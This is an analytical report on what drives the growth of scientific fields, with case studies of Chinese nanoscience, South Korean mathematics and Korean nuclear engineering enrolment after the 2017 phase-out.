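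Of the six fields, cosmic inflation came closest to proportional growth. Its number of authors rose in almost a straight line for over twenty years, and in the best fit it followed a pool that grew by 7 per cent a year. Quantum computing barely grew for two decades and then took off, and the model could reproduce this only if the pool began to grow in 1990. New algorithms and experiments in the mid-1990s had opened the subject to people from other specialties, so its pool expanded for reasons that had little to do with the number of graduates. Cosmic strings attracted fewer newcomers after measurements of the early universe favoured inflation, and prion research slowed when it ran short of funding.

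In an earlier study, *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) compared how Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles, spread through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. In their simplest fit, Japan started with a pool of about 34 people and the United States with about 114, yet the recruitment rate was 2.0 a year in Japan and 0.5 in the United States. The estimates are uncertain, since other versions of the model put the American pool anywhere between 99 and 479, but Japan had the highest recruitment rate in every version.

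The researchers attribute this to organisation. Japanese theorists founded a national group with its own newsletter in 1948, and a rapid expansion of the universities from 1949 let young physicists set up groups around the country. The Soviet Union was training physicists at a rate similar to that of the United States, but the Cold War cut Soviet physicists off from people who knew the diagrams, and the influential physicist Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his Moscow seminar, so adoption there started late and slowly. In all three countries, practically everyone who took up the diagrams had dealt repeatedly with people who already used them, and over 80 per cent of the early users were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers.

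This is good evidence that founding groups matter, but a technique spreads more easily than a field does. A physicist could start using Feynman diagrams without finding a new job.

### When scattered groups join up

A new field usually begins as separate teams that publish only among themselves. Later, chains of joint papers connect most of its authors in a single network. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, identified the point at which this network formed in nine fields.

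| Field | Years covered | Authors in total | Authors when the network joined up |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1988–2011 | 66,629 | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1960–2005 | 14,620 | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1981–2005 | 3,410 | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2011 | 4,190 | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 7,518 | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 2,292 | 228 |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 25,022 | 915 |
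| Nanotechnology | 1990–2010 | 333,990 | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 1974–2009 | 36,984 | 6,285 |

The networks join up because the number of links between co-authors grows faster than the number of authors. When the number of authors doubles, the number of links rises by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6, depending on the field. Around the time they join, the network looks like a string of tight teams with only a few people connecting each team to the next, so it could presumably split again if one or two of those people left.

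Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that all nine fields went through the same kind of transition, but the size at which it happened varies by a factor of about 350. A forecaster therefore can't use a standard number of researchers to decide when a field has become established. The counts are also worldwide, and a dozen researchers in one country may belong to a connected network through co-authors abroad. All nine fields eventually attracted thousands of authors, so the comparison can't show whether fields that never form a connected network stay small. The one contrasting case is cold fusion, one of eight fields in an earlier paper, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009). The number of co-author links in cold fusion grew only about as fast as the number of authors.

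### Crossing into other disciplines

A field can enlarge its pool of recruits by drawing on neighbouring disciplines, but this may take a long time. Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2009), in *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?*, traced research on kinesin, a protein that moves along fibres inside cells. This research began in biochemistry and cell biology in 1985 and had reached chemistry, physics and materials science by the 2000s. They modelled its spread as an epidemic among 171 subject categories, with stronger contact between subjects that cite each other more. They then estimated how long after exposure papers on kinesin began to appear in a subject.

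Kiss and colleagues estimated a delay of 4 years when they judged the fit by which subjects were active in a given year, and 15.5 years when they judged it by the total number of active subjects. Because the study covers only one topic and the estimates differ almost fourfold, they are a rough indication at most, and Kiss and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. A firmer result is that the model tracked the spread much better when it used the real pattern of citations than when it treated all links as equal, which about doubled its largest error. Topics seem to spread mainly between subjects that already exchange ideas, which agrees with what Miao and colleagues found about the specialities that countries acquire.

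### Critical mass

In the contact model, a single researcher can start a field if *b* is greater than *c*. But many research managers believe that a group below a certain size can't sustain itself. If that is true of recruitment, small fields may shrink no matter how many graduates the country has.

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure the threshold using the British government's 2008 assessment, in which expert panels graded the research of university groups in each discipline. In most disciplines, quality per head rose with group size up to a breakpoint and then rose more slowly or not at all. They argue that this happens because researchers benefit from talking to each other but can work closely with only a limited number of colleagues.

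They define critical mass as half the breakpoint because, above that size, a new post adds more total quality to a group still below the breakpoint than to one beyond it. Suppose quality per head is *q* + *kn* in a group of *n* people, up to a breakpoint of *M* people, and constant after that. Total quality in a group below the breakpoint is then *qn* + *kn*², so one more person adds about *q* + 2*kn*. In a group beyond the breakpoint, one more person adds *q* + *kM*. The two are equal when *n* is *M*/2.

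| Discipline | Critical mass (people in one university's group) |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer |
| Economics | 5.3 ± 1.4 |
| Applied mathematics, with some theoretical physics | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Biology | 10.4 ± 1.6 |
| Physics, mostly experimental | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Chemistry | 18.1 ± 6.4 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 |
| Computer science (three candidate values) | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

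For statistics and operational research, *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) found a breakpoint of 18, which implies a critical mass of 9. Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern there.

The order of the disciplines is plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully justify the name "critical mass". Kenna and Berche described critical mass as the size below which a group risks extinction, but they used gradings from a single assessment and didn't follow any groups to see which survived. In a later review, *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) accept that quality doesn't jump at the threshold and that nobody can observe the threshold directly. They also report that studies based on citations had found no sign of a critical mass in the usual sense.

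It is also uncertain whether size improves a group's quality, since good groups attract staff and money and may grow as a result. Kenna and Berche reply that if quality caused growth, quality would keep rising with size instead of levelling off. But this doesn't rule out a third factor that affects both, such as a university's wealth.

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, found no threshold in individual laboratories. Among 398 leaders of British life-science laboratories, the number of papers rose with laboratory size to the power 0.57, so a laboratory twice as large published about 1.5 times as many. Size explained less than a fifth of the variation. A laboratory averages seven people and is only part of a department, so this doesn't refute Kenna and Berche, but it suggests that small groups can still be productive.

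None of these studies measured recruitment. At most, they suggest that it matters how a country distributes its specialists. Fifty experimental physicists could form three groups above the threshold or ten groups well below it, and the ten smaller groups might train fewer successors in total, even though *A* is 50 in both cases.

### Pay, prestige and deliberate funding

The contact model has no separate terms for money or status. Better pay in industry would raise *c*, and a prize or a famous discovery would raise *b*, but both rates are inputs to the model. Small changes in these rates can affect the field's size more than large changes in the pool. If a doctoral programme raises *b* from 0.35 to 0.45 in the earlier example, the field has 234 members after ten years instead of 105, whereas doubling the pool gives only 113. If higher salaries elsewhere raise *c* from 0.10 to 0.20, early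 growth drops to 15 per cent a year and the ceiling drops to 43 per cent of the pool.

A ministry can also hire people whom no existing member recruited, for example by bringing specialists home from abroad. Vitanov and Ausloos describe models with an extra term for outside influence, which lets growth start from zero. Anyone who fits a model without this term will attribute growth from a funding programme to personal contact. Bettencourt and colleagues suspect that intense funding and media attention partly explain why the number of new papers grew considerably faster than the number of new authors in their two technological fields, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

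## China and the growth of nanoscience

Nanoscience is the study of structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, a scale at which familiar materials can become stronger, emit light or act as catalysts. In 1992 only a handful of laboratories worldwide worked on it, mostly in physics or chemistry, and the field had no journals of its own. China now publishes more than 100,000 nanoscience papers a year, far more than any other country. Its government set up several programmes for the field on known dates, so researchers can check whether growth followed the programmes or the supply of graduates.

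### From 820 papers to more than 100,000

*Globalization and de-globalization in nanotechnology research* (Mehta, Herron and colleagues, 2012) found no yearly counts of the people working on nanotechnology in each country, so the number of papers has to serve as a rough measure. The longest series of paper counts comes from Gerstner, Liu and colleagues in *Small Science in Big China*, a white paper by the publisher Springer Nature and two Chinese institutes. They searched the Science Citation Index, a large database of research papers, for terms such as "nanotube" and "quantum dot".

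Three other sources cover the years between and after. *Quality vs. quantity of publications in nanotechnology field* (Kostoff, Barth and Lau, 2008) counts the papers from 2003, using a search of more than 300 terms. *Does Size Matter?* (Levin, Jensen and Kreimer, 2016) covers 2010 to 2012. The statistics site StatNano publishes yearly counts, most recently in *Top 10 Countries by Nanotechnology Publications in 2024* (2025). China's share of all papers in 1997 and 2003 comes from *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (Zhou and Leydesdorff, 2009).

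| Year | Nanoscience papers, world | Nanoscience papers, China | China's share of nanoscience | China's share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 13,000 | 820 | 6% | 2.7% |
| 2003 | 47,945 | 6,717 | 14% | 5.5% |
| 2010–2012, yearly average | 113,450 | 26,774 | 24% | 10.6% |
| 2016 | 154,000 | 52,000 | 34% | almost 25% |
| 2019 | 178,000 | 74,000 | 42% | – |
| 2021 | about 202,000 | 85,758 | 43% | – |
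| 2024 | 256,000 | about 118,000 | 46% | – |

Each source used its own search terms, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Even the year in which China caught up with the United States depends on the search, with Mehta and colleagues putting it at 2008 and Gerstner and colleagues at 2010. The last column also combines figures from different databases. Levin and colleagues divided by a much broader set of papers than Gerstner's group did, which probably explains part of the jump from 10.6 per cent to almost 25.

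Nanoscience was small in 1997, but it already made up about 5 or 6 per cent of Chinese papers in the index, which is too large a share for a niche field as defined here. It is a collection of specialties, and one of them, such as carbon nanotubes, would be a closer match for string theory.

### Nanoscience against the rest of Chinese science

Chinese nanoscience papers rose 63-fold between 1997 and 2016. The educated workforce can't have grown nearly as much. About 9 per cent of Chinese adults had a bachelor's degree in 2020, or roughly 100 million people. If that number had also grown 63-fold, China would have started with about 1.6 million graduates. The country already had over half a million full-time equivalent researchers in 1996, so a third of those graduates would have had to be researchers. Even if the workforce had grown tenfold, the elasticity of papers with respect to the workforce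 would be 1.8.

The number of researchers is a closer comparison. According to Mehta and colleagues, it rose 2.1-fold, from around 750,000 in 2001 to 1.6 million in 2008. (They call these people R&D personnel, but the 2008 figure matches the count of researchers.) Nanoscience papers grew by an average of 24 per cent a year, which would amount to a 4.5-fold rise over those seven years and an elasticity against researchers of 2.0.

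The number of Chinese papers in all fields also grew faster than the number of researchers. The world's output doubled between 1997 and 2016, while China's share rose from 2 or 2.7 per cent, depending on the source, to almost a quarter. Total Chinese output therefore rose 18-fold to 24-fold, or 16 to 18 per cent a year, and its elasticity with respect to the number of researchers was 1.4 to 1.5. Much of this growth must come from each researcher publishing more papers, at least in the journals the index covers. Chinese doctoral students are now expected to publish in one of those journals, and funding increasingly depends on publication records.

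If papers per researcher rose equally in nanoscience and in other fields, subtracting the excess above 1 in the elasticity for all fields from the elasticity for nanoscience leaves 1.4 to 1.6 for the number of people working in nanoscience. Nanoscience probably grew faster than the number of Chinese researchers, but by much less than the raw paper counts suggest.

Most of the growth therefore came from the expansion of Chinese research as a whole. On a logarithmic scale, that expansion accounts for 70 to 77 per cent of the 63-fold rise. The rest came from nanoscience's share of Chinese papers, which grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5. In the rest of the world, nanoscience's share of papers rose about fivefold over the same years. China moved into nanoscience early, and other countries then narrowed the gap. China's revealed comparative advantage in the field fell from about 2.4 in 1997 to 1.4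 in 2016. Part of that fall is automatic, because China now makes up so much of the world total, but the comparison with the rest of the world isn't affected by this.

Since then, nanoscience seems to have stopped growing faster than Chinese science as a whole. Based on StatNano's counts, Chinese nanoscience papers grew by about 10 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024. All Chinese science and engineering papers grew at the same rate from 2013 to 2023, according to NCSES. Science and engineering doctorates grew by 6.5 per cent a year between 2015 and 2022, so the elasticity with respect to doctorates is about 1.5 for nanoscience and 1.6 for Chinese science as a whole. The periods don't match exactly, but the two elasticities are too close to suggest that nanoscience is still growing faster.

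Nanoscience's share of Chinese papers may even have fallen slightly. StatNano put it at more than 16 per cent in 2019, and its *Top 20 Countries in Publishing Nano Articles in 2021* put it at 14.1 per cent two years later. The two counts may not cover the same journals, so the drop could be an artefact. Although the field's share of Chinese research has levelled off, the number of papers is still rising, so there is no sign of saturation yet.

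### What the state did, and when

The Chinese government supported nanoscience from the start, but at first with very little money. Wan and Bai (2016) estimate that state funding totaled about US$7 million over the ten years before they wrote *Nano-science and Nano-technology in China*. The article dates from the early 2000s, and the Chinese Chemical Society later put it online. The 2001 plan was much larger, as the journalist David Cyranoski reported that year.

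| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | "Climbing" project on nanomaterials | part of the US$7 million |
| 1990s | Nearly 1,000 small grants from the National Natural Science Foundation | – |
| 1999 | National basic research project on nanomaterials and nanostructures | – |
| 2000 | National steering committee | – |
| 2000 | Joint project of 11 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | over US$3 million |
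| 2001 | Five-year investment plan for nanoscience | 2.5 billion renminbi (US$300 million) |
| 2003 | National Center for Nanoscience and Technology, in Beijing | 250–500 million renminbi, from the 2001 plan |
| 2006 | National science plan for 2006–2020 makes nanoscience one of four priorities in basic research | largest budget of the four |
| 2007 | New steering committee to carry out the nanoscience part of the plan | – |

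The steering committee brought together the bodies that controlled research money, including the science and education ministries, the Academy and the Natural Science Foundation. According to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2007), the science minister chaired the new committee of 2007, whose members included the finance ministry and the military's equipment department. The Academy later added its own programme, worth around 1 billion renminbi.

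If these steps caused the growth, China's share of the world's nanoscience papers should have risen faster after 2000. Mehta and colleagues give that share for four years, and the rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | China's share of nanoscience papers | Rise per year, in percentage points | Growth of the share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2000 | 3.3% to 12.5% | 1.2 | 18% |
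| 2000–2005 | 12.5% to 21.7% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 2005–2009 | 21.7% to 26.8% | 1.3 | 5% |

Measured in percentage points, the growth of China's share of nanoscience sped up after 2000 and slowed again around the time of the 2006 plan. In proportional terms it slowed throughout. Some slowdown was inevitable, because a share can't keep growing by 18 per cent a year, but Chinese science as a whole didn't slow down in the same way. Zhou and Leydesdorff's figures imply that China's share of all papers grew by 13 per cent a year from 1993 to 2000 and by 14 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004. Nanoscience didn't pull further ahead of other Chinese fields after the 2001 plan, as it should have if the plan had a large effect of its own.

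This is surprising because planned spending rose from about US$0.7 million a year in the 1990s to US$60 million a year. The earlier figure probably leaves out salaries and institutes' ordinary budgets, so the true increase was smaller, but it must still have been large. More than 50 universities and 20 of the Academy's institutes were already working on nanoscience by the time the new money arrived, so the steering committee and the national centre came after the boom had begun.

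The earlier and much cheaper programmes could still have started the growth. The Climbing project began in 1990, before the data series starts, so we can't compare growth before and after it. In the contact model, a young field's growth depends mainly on how many people each member recruits, and a thousand small grants spread over many universities might raise that number more cheaply than one large institute. The later money may also have paid for posts that kept growth from slowing sooner. The dates can't rule this out, because nobody knows how the field would have grown on its old budget.

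The national centre is too small to have produced much of the output itself. It had published 1,699 papers by the end of 2016, about as many as the whole country published in twelve days of that year, and had 278 employees at the end of 2023, according to RAND's *National Center for Nano Science and Technology*. Its influence would have to come through the students it trained, the instruments it shared and the 19 laboratories it founded jointly with the Academy and two universities.

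Gerstner and colleagues also credit researchers who came back from abroad. Zhou and Leydesdorff cite a 2004 count in which 81 per cent of the members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had returned from overseas, but that figure covers all fields and only their most eminent scientists. The record of joint papers suggests that returnees were a minority among the new nanoscientists. Returnees tend to keep writing with their former colleagues abroad, yet the fraction of Chinese nanoscience papers with a foreign co-author fell from 18.5 per cent in 2000 to 13.8 per cent in 2005, as output rose fast, before recovering to 16.9 per cent by 2009. A few returnees could still have been important as founders if they trained many students in China.

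Much of the most-cited work in Chinese nanoscience has state funding. Marini and Sá (2026), in *U.S.-China Rivalry and Scientific Nationalism in Nanotechnology*, examined nearly 50,000 papers from 2012 to 2024, the most-cited tenth of the field. Authors in mainland China contributed to 61.8 per cent of them, and 53 per cent acknowledged a Chinese funding agency, while about a quarter named no funding agency. Chinese nanoscience would therefore presumably shrink if public grants stopped, however many graduates the universities produced.

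### Four groups of countries

Levin and colleagues asked whether a country's size determines what kind of nanoscience it does. They collected 340,350 papers from 2010 to 2012 and linked those that cited many of the same works, which divided the field into 36 subfields such as drug delivery, zinc oxide nanowires and polymer solar cells. They then calculated each country's revealed comparative advantage in every subfield and sorted the countries into four groups with similar profiles:

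- Rich countries with long research traditions, mostly founding members of the OECD, which lean towards biology and medicine.
- Formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe, which lean towards physics and metallurgy.
- Emerging research countries that specialise in electronic devices, led by South Korea, China and Malaysia.
- Emerging research countries that specialise in standard chemical and physical ways of making materials, led by Iran and South Africa.

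India's heavy emphasis on nanoscience is typical of the emerging countries, though the article doesn't name India as leading a group.

| Country | Share of all papers | Share of nanoscience papers | Nanoscience as a share of the country's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.6% | 23.6% | 10.9% |
| South Korea | 2.5% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| India | 2.5% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| United States | 24.3% | 21.9% | 4.4% |

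A country's total output had little to do with its profile. China and Bulgaria had similar profiles despite their very different sizes, while Ukraine, Pakistan and Thailand had quite different profiles even though each had published about 20,000 papers in all fields. Levin and colleagues think that countries enter nanoscience through whatever they were already good at. They also suggest that a central funding agency can steer a young research community into a new field more easily than an old one, which can't move 15 per cent of its scientists in a few years. That would explain why no country in their data had both a large share of nanoscience and a large share of cell biology or biochemistry, which take longer to build up.

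The rows for South Korea and India are probably the most useful for the question of graduates. India has many times as many graduates as South Korea, but the two countries have research systems of broadly similar size and published almost the same number of papers. Their nanoscience output was also similar, with South Korea slightly ahead. The size of the field seems to have followed the number of researchers rather than graduates.

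India overtook the United States in 2022 and now publishes the second-most nanoscience papers, after China. South Korea is fourth. But among the papers Marini and Sá studied, the most-cited tenth, South Korean authors appear on 7.5 per cent and Indian authors on 2.6 per cent.

China's place among the electronics countries is less certain than the grouping implies. Gerstner and colleagues found that China was strongest in catalysis and relatively weak in nanomaterials for electronics, where the United States led. They looked only at 30 leading journals from 2014 to 2016, so the grouping and their finding could both be right if much of China's work on devices appeared elsewhere.

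### New research or new labels

Some of the apparent growth in nanoscience may be relabelling. A chemist who studied fine powders in 1990 could describe the same work as nanoparticle research in 2005, and might well have done so once there was a national programme to apply to. The chemist would then appear in searches for "nano" terms as a new nanoscientist. Relabelling is a plausible concern in China because, as Wan and Bai acknowledge, most Chinese work at the turn of the century consisted of preparing materials, including powders by the tonne.

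The field's boundaries are loose. Gerstner and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned atomic force microscopy, a technique that researchers in many subjects use. *An evaluation of impacts in "Nanoscience & nanotechnology"* describes the database category of that name as mixed. Of its 58 journals, 15 form a coherent core in physics and chemistry, and the others divide into groups such as nanomedicine and the study of tiny liquid flows. By contrast, Muñoz-Écija, Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla-Rodríguez (2017), in *Identification and visualization of the intellectual structure and the main research lines*, analysed 198,275 papers from the same category and concluded that nanoscience is a young discipline in its own right. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a new discipline has to get its first members from older ones.

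*Is the United States losing ground in science?* (2009) reports that the American patent office created a nanotechnology class in 2004 and then moved older patents into it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Nanotechnology Patents Top the World* (2025) puts China's share of all nanotechnology patents granted since 2000 at 43 per cent, but because patents have been relabelled in this way, that figure is not an independent check on the paper counts.

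A better check is to define the field by its journals, so that the result doesn't depend on authors' choice of words. Zhou and Leydesdorff did this with 85 nanotechnology-relevant journals in chemistry, physics and materials science. Physics Today's *China's exponential growth in nanotechnology* (2006) reported that China's share of the papers in these journals had reached 8.34 per cent by about 2005. Its share of all papers was 6.5 per cent in 2004. The ratio is about 1.3, roughly what one would expect from China's general strength in chemistry and materials science. Keyword searches for the same period give a ratio of 2.5 or more. The gap could mean that Chinese authors used "nano" terms more freely than others, or that they did more nanoscale work within the same journals.

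Narrower sets of journals show faster growth. China's share of the journal *Nanotechnology* rose from zero to 15 per cent in six years. *The delineation of nanoscience and nanotechnology in terms of journals and patents* (2009) picked out 12 journals by their position in the network of citations between physics, chemistry and the life sciences, and China's share of both papers and citations in those journals was rising. The rise in citations is some evidence of real growth, because relabelling a paper as nanoscience doesn't get it cited. Kostoff and colleagues found a similar improvement among the most-cited 1 per cent of nanoscience papers. China's share of these was 0.16 times its share of all nanoscience papers in 1998, and 0.45 times by 2003.

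If none of the 1997 papers were relabelled, between 62 and 72 per cent of the 2016 papers would have to be relabelled for relabelling alone to explain why the field grew faster than Chinese science as a whole. That share seems high, although nobody has measured it. A direct test would check whether individual authors had published on similar materials before they began to use the word "nano".

Forecasts for any field that becomes fashionable are likely to have the same problem. When people in neighbouring subjects adopt the field's label, the count can double within a few years without any new graduates, and it can fall just as quickly when they drop the label.

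### Chinese fields that lagged

The most informative comparison would be with a small Chinese field that drew on the same universities but had no programme of its own. Taxonomy, the naming and classifying of species, is a plausible candidate because it depends on posts in museums and herbaria and on specialists who each know one group of organisms. But there seem to be no long-term counts of Chinese taxonomists, so it is unknown whether the field grew as fast as the number of graduates.

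Gerstner and colleagues note that China typically lags behind the United States and Europe in both the output and the impact of its life science research, even though its universities expanded for biologists and chemists in the same years. A shortage of graduates therefore wouldn't explain why the life sciences lagged while nanoscience led. If Levin and colleagues are right, the difference is that nanoscience is relatively cheap to enter, while biology needs research communities that take decades to form.

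A field can lag behind other countries and still grow faster than its own country's workforce, as Chinese biology may well have done. Chinese fields fared very differently with the same supply of graduates, but this doesn't give an example of one that grew more slowly than the workforce (an elasticity below 1).

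## South Korea's mathematicians and nuclear engineers

In China, universities, research budgets and nanoscience all expanded at once, so it is hard to tell which drove the others. South Korea has two small fields in which funding or job prospects changed on known dates. Mathematics grew while the state founded institutes and began to pay for graduate students. The government announced a phase-out of nuclear power in 2017, and the next government reversed it in 2022. Job prospects in nuclear engineering therefore changed twice in five years, while the country's educated workforce changed little.

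### From Group I to Group V

The International Mathematical Union (IMU) organises a world congress every four years and awards the Fields Medal. Its members are countries, which it sorts into five groups. According to the IMU's *Candidacy for Membership*, a Group I country has one vote and a Group V country has five, but Group V dues are twelve times those of Group I.

South Korea joined the International Mathematical Union in Group I in 1981 and moved up to Group II in 1993 (Korean Mathematical Society, *IMU group V membership application*, 2021). In September 2006 the Korean Mathematical Society's president, Min (2006), asked the union to move Korea to Group III or IV. The union's secretary, Grötschel, put the move to Group IV to a vote (*Change of Group of Adherence of Republic of Korea*, 2007), and Korea entered that group in 2007. The union's executive committee unanimously supported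 Korea's next request, to move to Group V, and Holden sent it to the members (*Application for change of group of adherence of Republic of Korea*, 2021). Korea has belonged to Group V since February 2022 (Holden, *Result on application from the Republic of Korea*, 2022).

These promotions are poor evidence of how many mathematicians Korea has. The International Mathematical Union's *The Procedure to Become an IMU Member or an IMU Associated Member* (2021) sets no numerical threshold and provides no application form. Countries usually send figures on their professors, research mathematicians and papers, the executive committee makes a recommendation, and the members vote. In 2020, Israel published 893 mathematics papers and was already in Group V, while Korea published 1,676 and was still in Group IV.

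### More papers from about as many mathematicians

Mathematics is a niche field in South Korea. The Korean Mathematical Society has 2,600 members, equal to about 0.6 per cent of the country's researchers. There seems to be no long series of headcounts, so this section uses the number of papers instead. Both of the society's applications count papers by Korea-based authors in journals covered by the Science Citation Index Expanded.

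| Period | Papers per year | Growth per year | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 78 to 200 | 27% | Korea Institute for Advanced Study founded (1996) |
| 1996–1999 | 200 to 329 | 18% | Brain Korea 21 begins (1999) |
| 1999–2005 | 329 to 698 | 13% | National Institute for Mathematical Sciences founded (2005) |
| 2007–2013 | 829 to 1,417 | 9% | Institute for Basic Science founded (2011) |
| 2013–2018 | 1,417 to 1,298 | −2% | World congress in Seoul (2014) |
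| 2018–2020 | 1,298 to 1,676 | 14% | – |

The number of Korean mathematics papers rose almost ninefold between 1992 and 2005. Even if the number of Korean researchers had tripled in those thirteen years, growing nearly twice as fast as it did from 2018 to 2022, the elasticity of mathematics papers with respect to researchers would be about 2.

From 2007 to 2020, the number of papers only doubled. Some of that increase probably came from the index covering more journals, since the eleven countries then in Group V published 1.94 times as many papers in 2020 as in 2007 (1.52 times without China). Mathematics has also stopped growing faster than the rest of Korean science. Its papers rose by 2.4 per cent a year from 2013 to 2020, while all Korean science and engineering papers rose by 2.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023, according to NCSES.

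The number of mathematicians may hardly have grown. The society had 2,574 members in 2006 and 2,600 in 2021, and 42 universities offered doctorates in the subject in both years, while the total number of Korean researchers rose by about a fifth between 2018 and 2022 alone. Membership is a rough guide, because mathematicians can publish without joining and some members may not do research. But if it even roughly reflects the size of the field, the elasticity of mathematicians with respect to researchers was close to zero. Papers per member, meanwhile, rose from 0.27 to 0.64 a year.

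Existing mathematicians could have produced many of the extra papers. *History, tradition, and development of journals of the Korean Mathematical Society* describes the years before 1980 as an era of education and the years since as an era of research. Professors who had mainly taught could begin to publish without universities creating new posts. Paper counts can also rise when indexes add old journals. The *Kyungpook Mathematical Journal* has existed since 1958, but Scopus has listed it only since 2010.

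Figures from individual departments also suggest that posts grew slowly. KAIST, a state university specialising in science and technology, had 18 mathematics professors in 1990 and 33 in 2021. It awarded about 300 mathematics doctorates over the same period, or about ten a year. If professors stay for thirty years, a department of 33 needs about one replacement a year, so nearly all of KAIST's new mathematics PhDs have to find work elsewhere.

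Women's employment in Korean mathematics shows how little the supply of graduates can matter. Universities hired many women in the 1970s and early 1980s because they were short of mathematics teachers. According to the Korean Mathematical Society, the number of women employed as mathematicians then didn't grow for two decades. In the early 1990s, women made up more than 40 per cent of mathematics students but held only a handful of posts in mathematics departments. In 2003 the government introduced recruitment quotas for women at public universities.

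The share of South Korea's researchers who work in mathematics also seems low by international standards. Korea has a very high number of researchers per head, but seven of the eleven Group V countries published more mathematics papers per head than Korea in 2020. Germany published 49 per million people and Korea 33. A forecast based on Korea's total number of researchers would have put Korea well ahead of Germany.

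### Institutes, student grants and the Seoul congress

The government founded the Korea Institute for Advanced Study (KIAS) in 1996 to do basic research. By 2006 it was spending about US$12 million a year on mathematics and physics, according to Min. Its School of Mathematics has only about ten professors and ten research scholars, but they are prominent. Koreans gave 16 invited lectures at the world congresses from 2006 to 2022 (counting the two planned for 2022), and eight of those lectures were by speakers affiliated with KIAS. For four of the eight, the speaker also had an American affiliation. KIAS therefore seems to have raised the field's standing and strengthened its links with Koreans abroad more than it has enlarged the field.

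Brain Korea 21 (BK21), a state programme that began in 1999, supports graduate students instead. In 2006 it paid for eight centres in mathematics, at a cost of about US$5 million a year, and it now supports most of the mathematics graduate students at Yonsei University in Seoul. Grants like these raise the recruitment rate in the contact model, but they don't create permanent posts for the students after they graduate.

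In percentage terms, the number of papers grew fastest before either programme existed, and growth slowed after each began. In absolute terms, growth was faster in the later period, with output rising by about 30 papers a year between 1992 and 1996 and by about 60 a year between 1999 and 2005. BK21 may have kept growth from slowing sooner, but something else must have started it. In its account of the early 1990s, the Korean Mathematical Society mentions new research centres at Kyungpook and Seoul National Universities, which may have contributed.

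More money didn't bring steady growth later either. The application gives two conflicting sets of figures for state grants in mathematics, but both show the budget rising 2.2-fold between 2010 and 2021. Yet the number of Korean papers fell by 8 per cent from 2013 to 2018, while the Group V countries' output rose by 16 per cent. The jump after 2018 might be a delayed effect of the grants. It could also be partly a general trend, because output rose by 29 per cent in Korea and 21 per cent in the Group V countries from 2018 to 2020.

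The Seoul congress of August 2014 drew 5,217 registrants from 122 countries. It came at the end of the long rise in papers, and output then fell slightly for four years, so the congress looks more like a result of the field's growth than a cause. Koreans gave six invited lectures in Seoul, compared with two at the previous congress and three at the next. The society also cited the congress as an achievement when it applied for Group V.

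### Pure and applied mathematics

Growth was probably uneven across the branches of mathematics, although the society doesn't publish counts for each. The society wrote in its application that Korea has so far emphasised pure mathematics, and that applied and industrial mathematics now need to expand quickly. Three of the 16 invited lectures were in algebraic and complex geometry, the same number as in mathematical physics, statistics and mathematical modelling combined. But invitations reflect what the congress organisers value, so they are weak evidence of how many people work in each branch.

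The state has since pushed the field towards applications. Between 2015 and 2017 it began funding four new university centres for applied algebra, numerical computation, data analysis and industrial problems. One of them, at Pusan National University, has built models of fish stocks and credit card defaults. The centres draw many of their members from existing departments. The one at Sungkyunkwan University, for example, has 12 professors from three organisations, 12 postdoctoral researchers and 20 graduate students. The number of people counted as applied mathematicians could therefore grow quickly without more graduates or permanent posts, as with relabelling in nanoscience.

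### Nuclear engineering after 2017

South Korean nuclear engineering had expanded rapidly before the phase-out. According to the Korean Nuclear Society's *Research on Nuclear Human Resource Development Strategies* (2025), fewer than 300 people a year graduated in the subject until about 2010, counting all degrees. By 2017 the number was 620, or more than 700 in another series in the report. The society links the increase to hopes around 2010 that the industry would grow, though a slight rise in births around 1990 may have helped.

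The government announced the phase-out in October 2017. Over the following year, the employment rate of people leaving nuclear departments at seven major graduate schools fell by 11.3 percentage points, according to Kim and Moon, in *The Shadow of Nuclear Phase-Out... Nuclear Talent Faces 'Employment Disaster'*. The newspaper Asia Economy reports how many students entered or were studying the subject:

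| Group | Before | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New students, all levels, nationwide | 802 (2016) | 524 | −35% |
| New master's students, nationwide | 182 (2016) | 106 | −42% |
| Students enrolled in nuclear engineering at KAIST | 64 (2017) | 21 | −67% |
| Students enrolled in nuclear engineering at Hanyang University | 195 (2017) | 144 | −26% |

The KAIST figures almost certainly cover only undergraduates, since the department has far more graduate students than that. The table gives only the first and last years, so it doesn't show how quickly numbers fell.

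Smaller age groups explain part of the national drop. Births in South Korea fell from 715,000 in 1995 to 439,000 in 2005. If they fell by the same number each year, the age group that reached university in 2020 was about a sixth smaller than the 2016 group. Adjusting every degree level for this would still leave a fall of about a fifth in new nuclear students. Smaller age groups should have affected master's students less, because most of those who started between 2016 and 2020 were born when births were still near their peak, yet their numbers fell the most nationally. A shortage of young people also can't explain why KAIST lost two-thirds of its students. Job expectations are the most likely cause of most of the decline.

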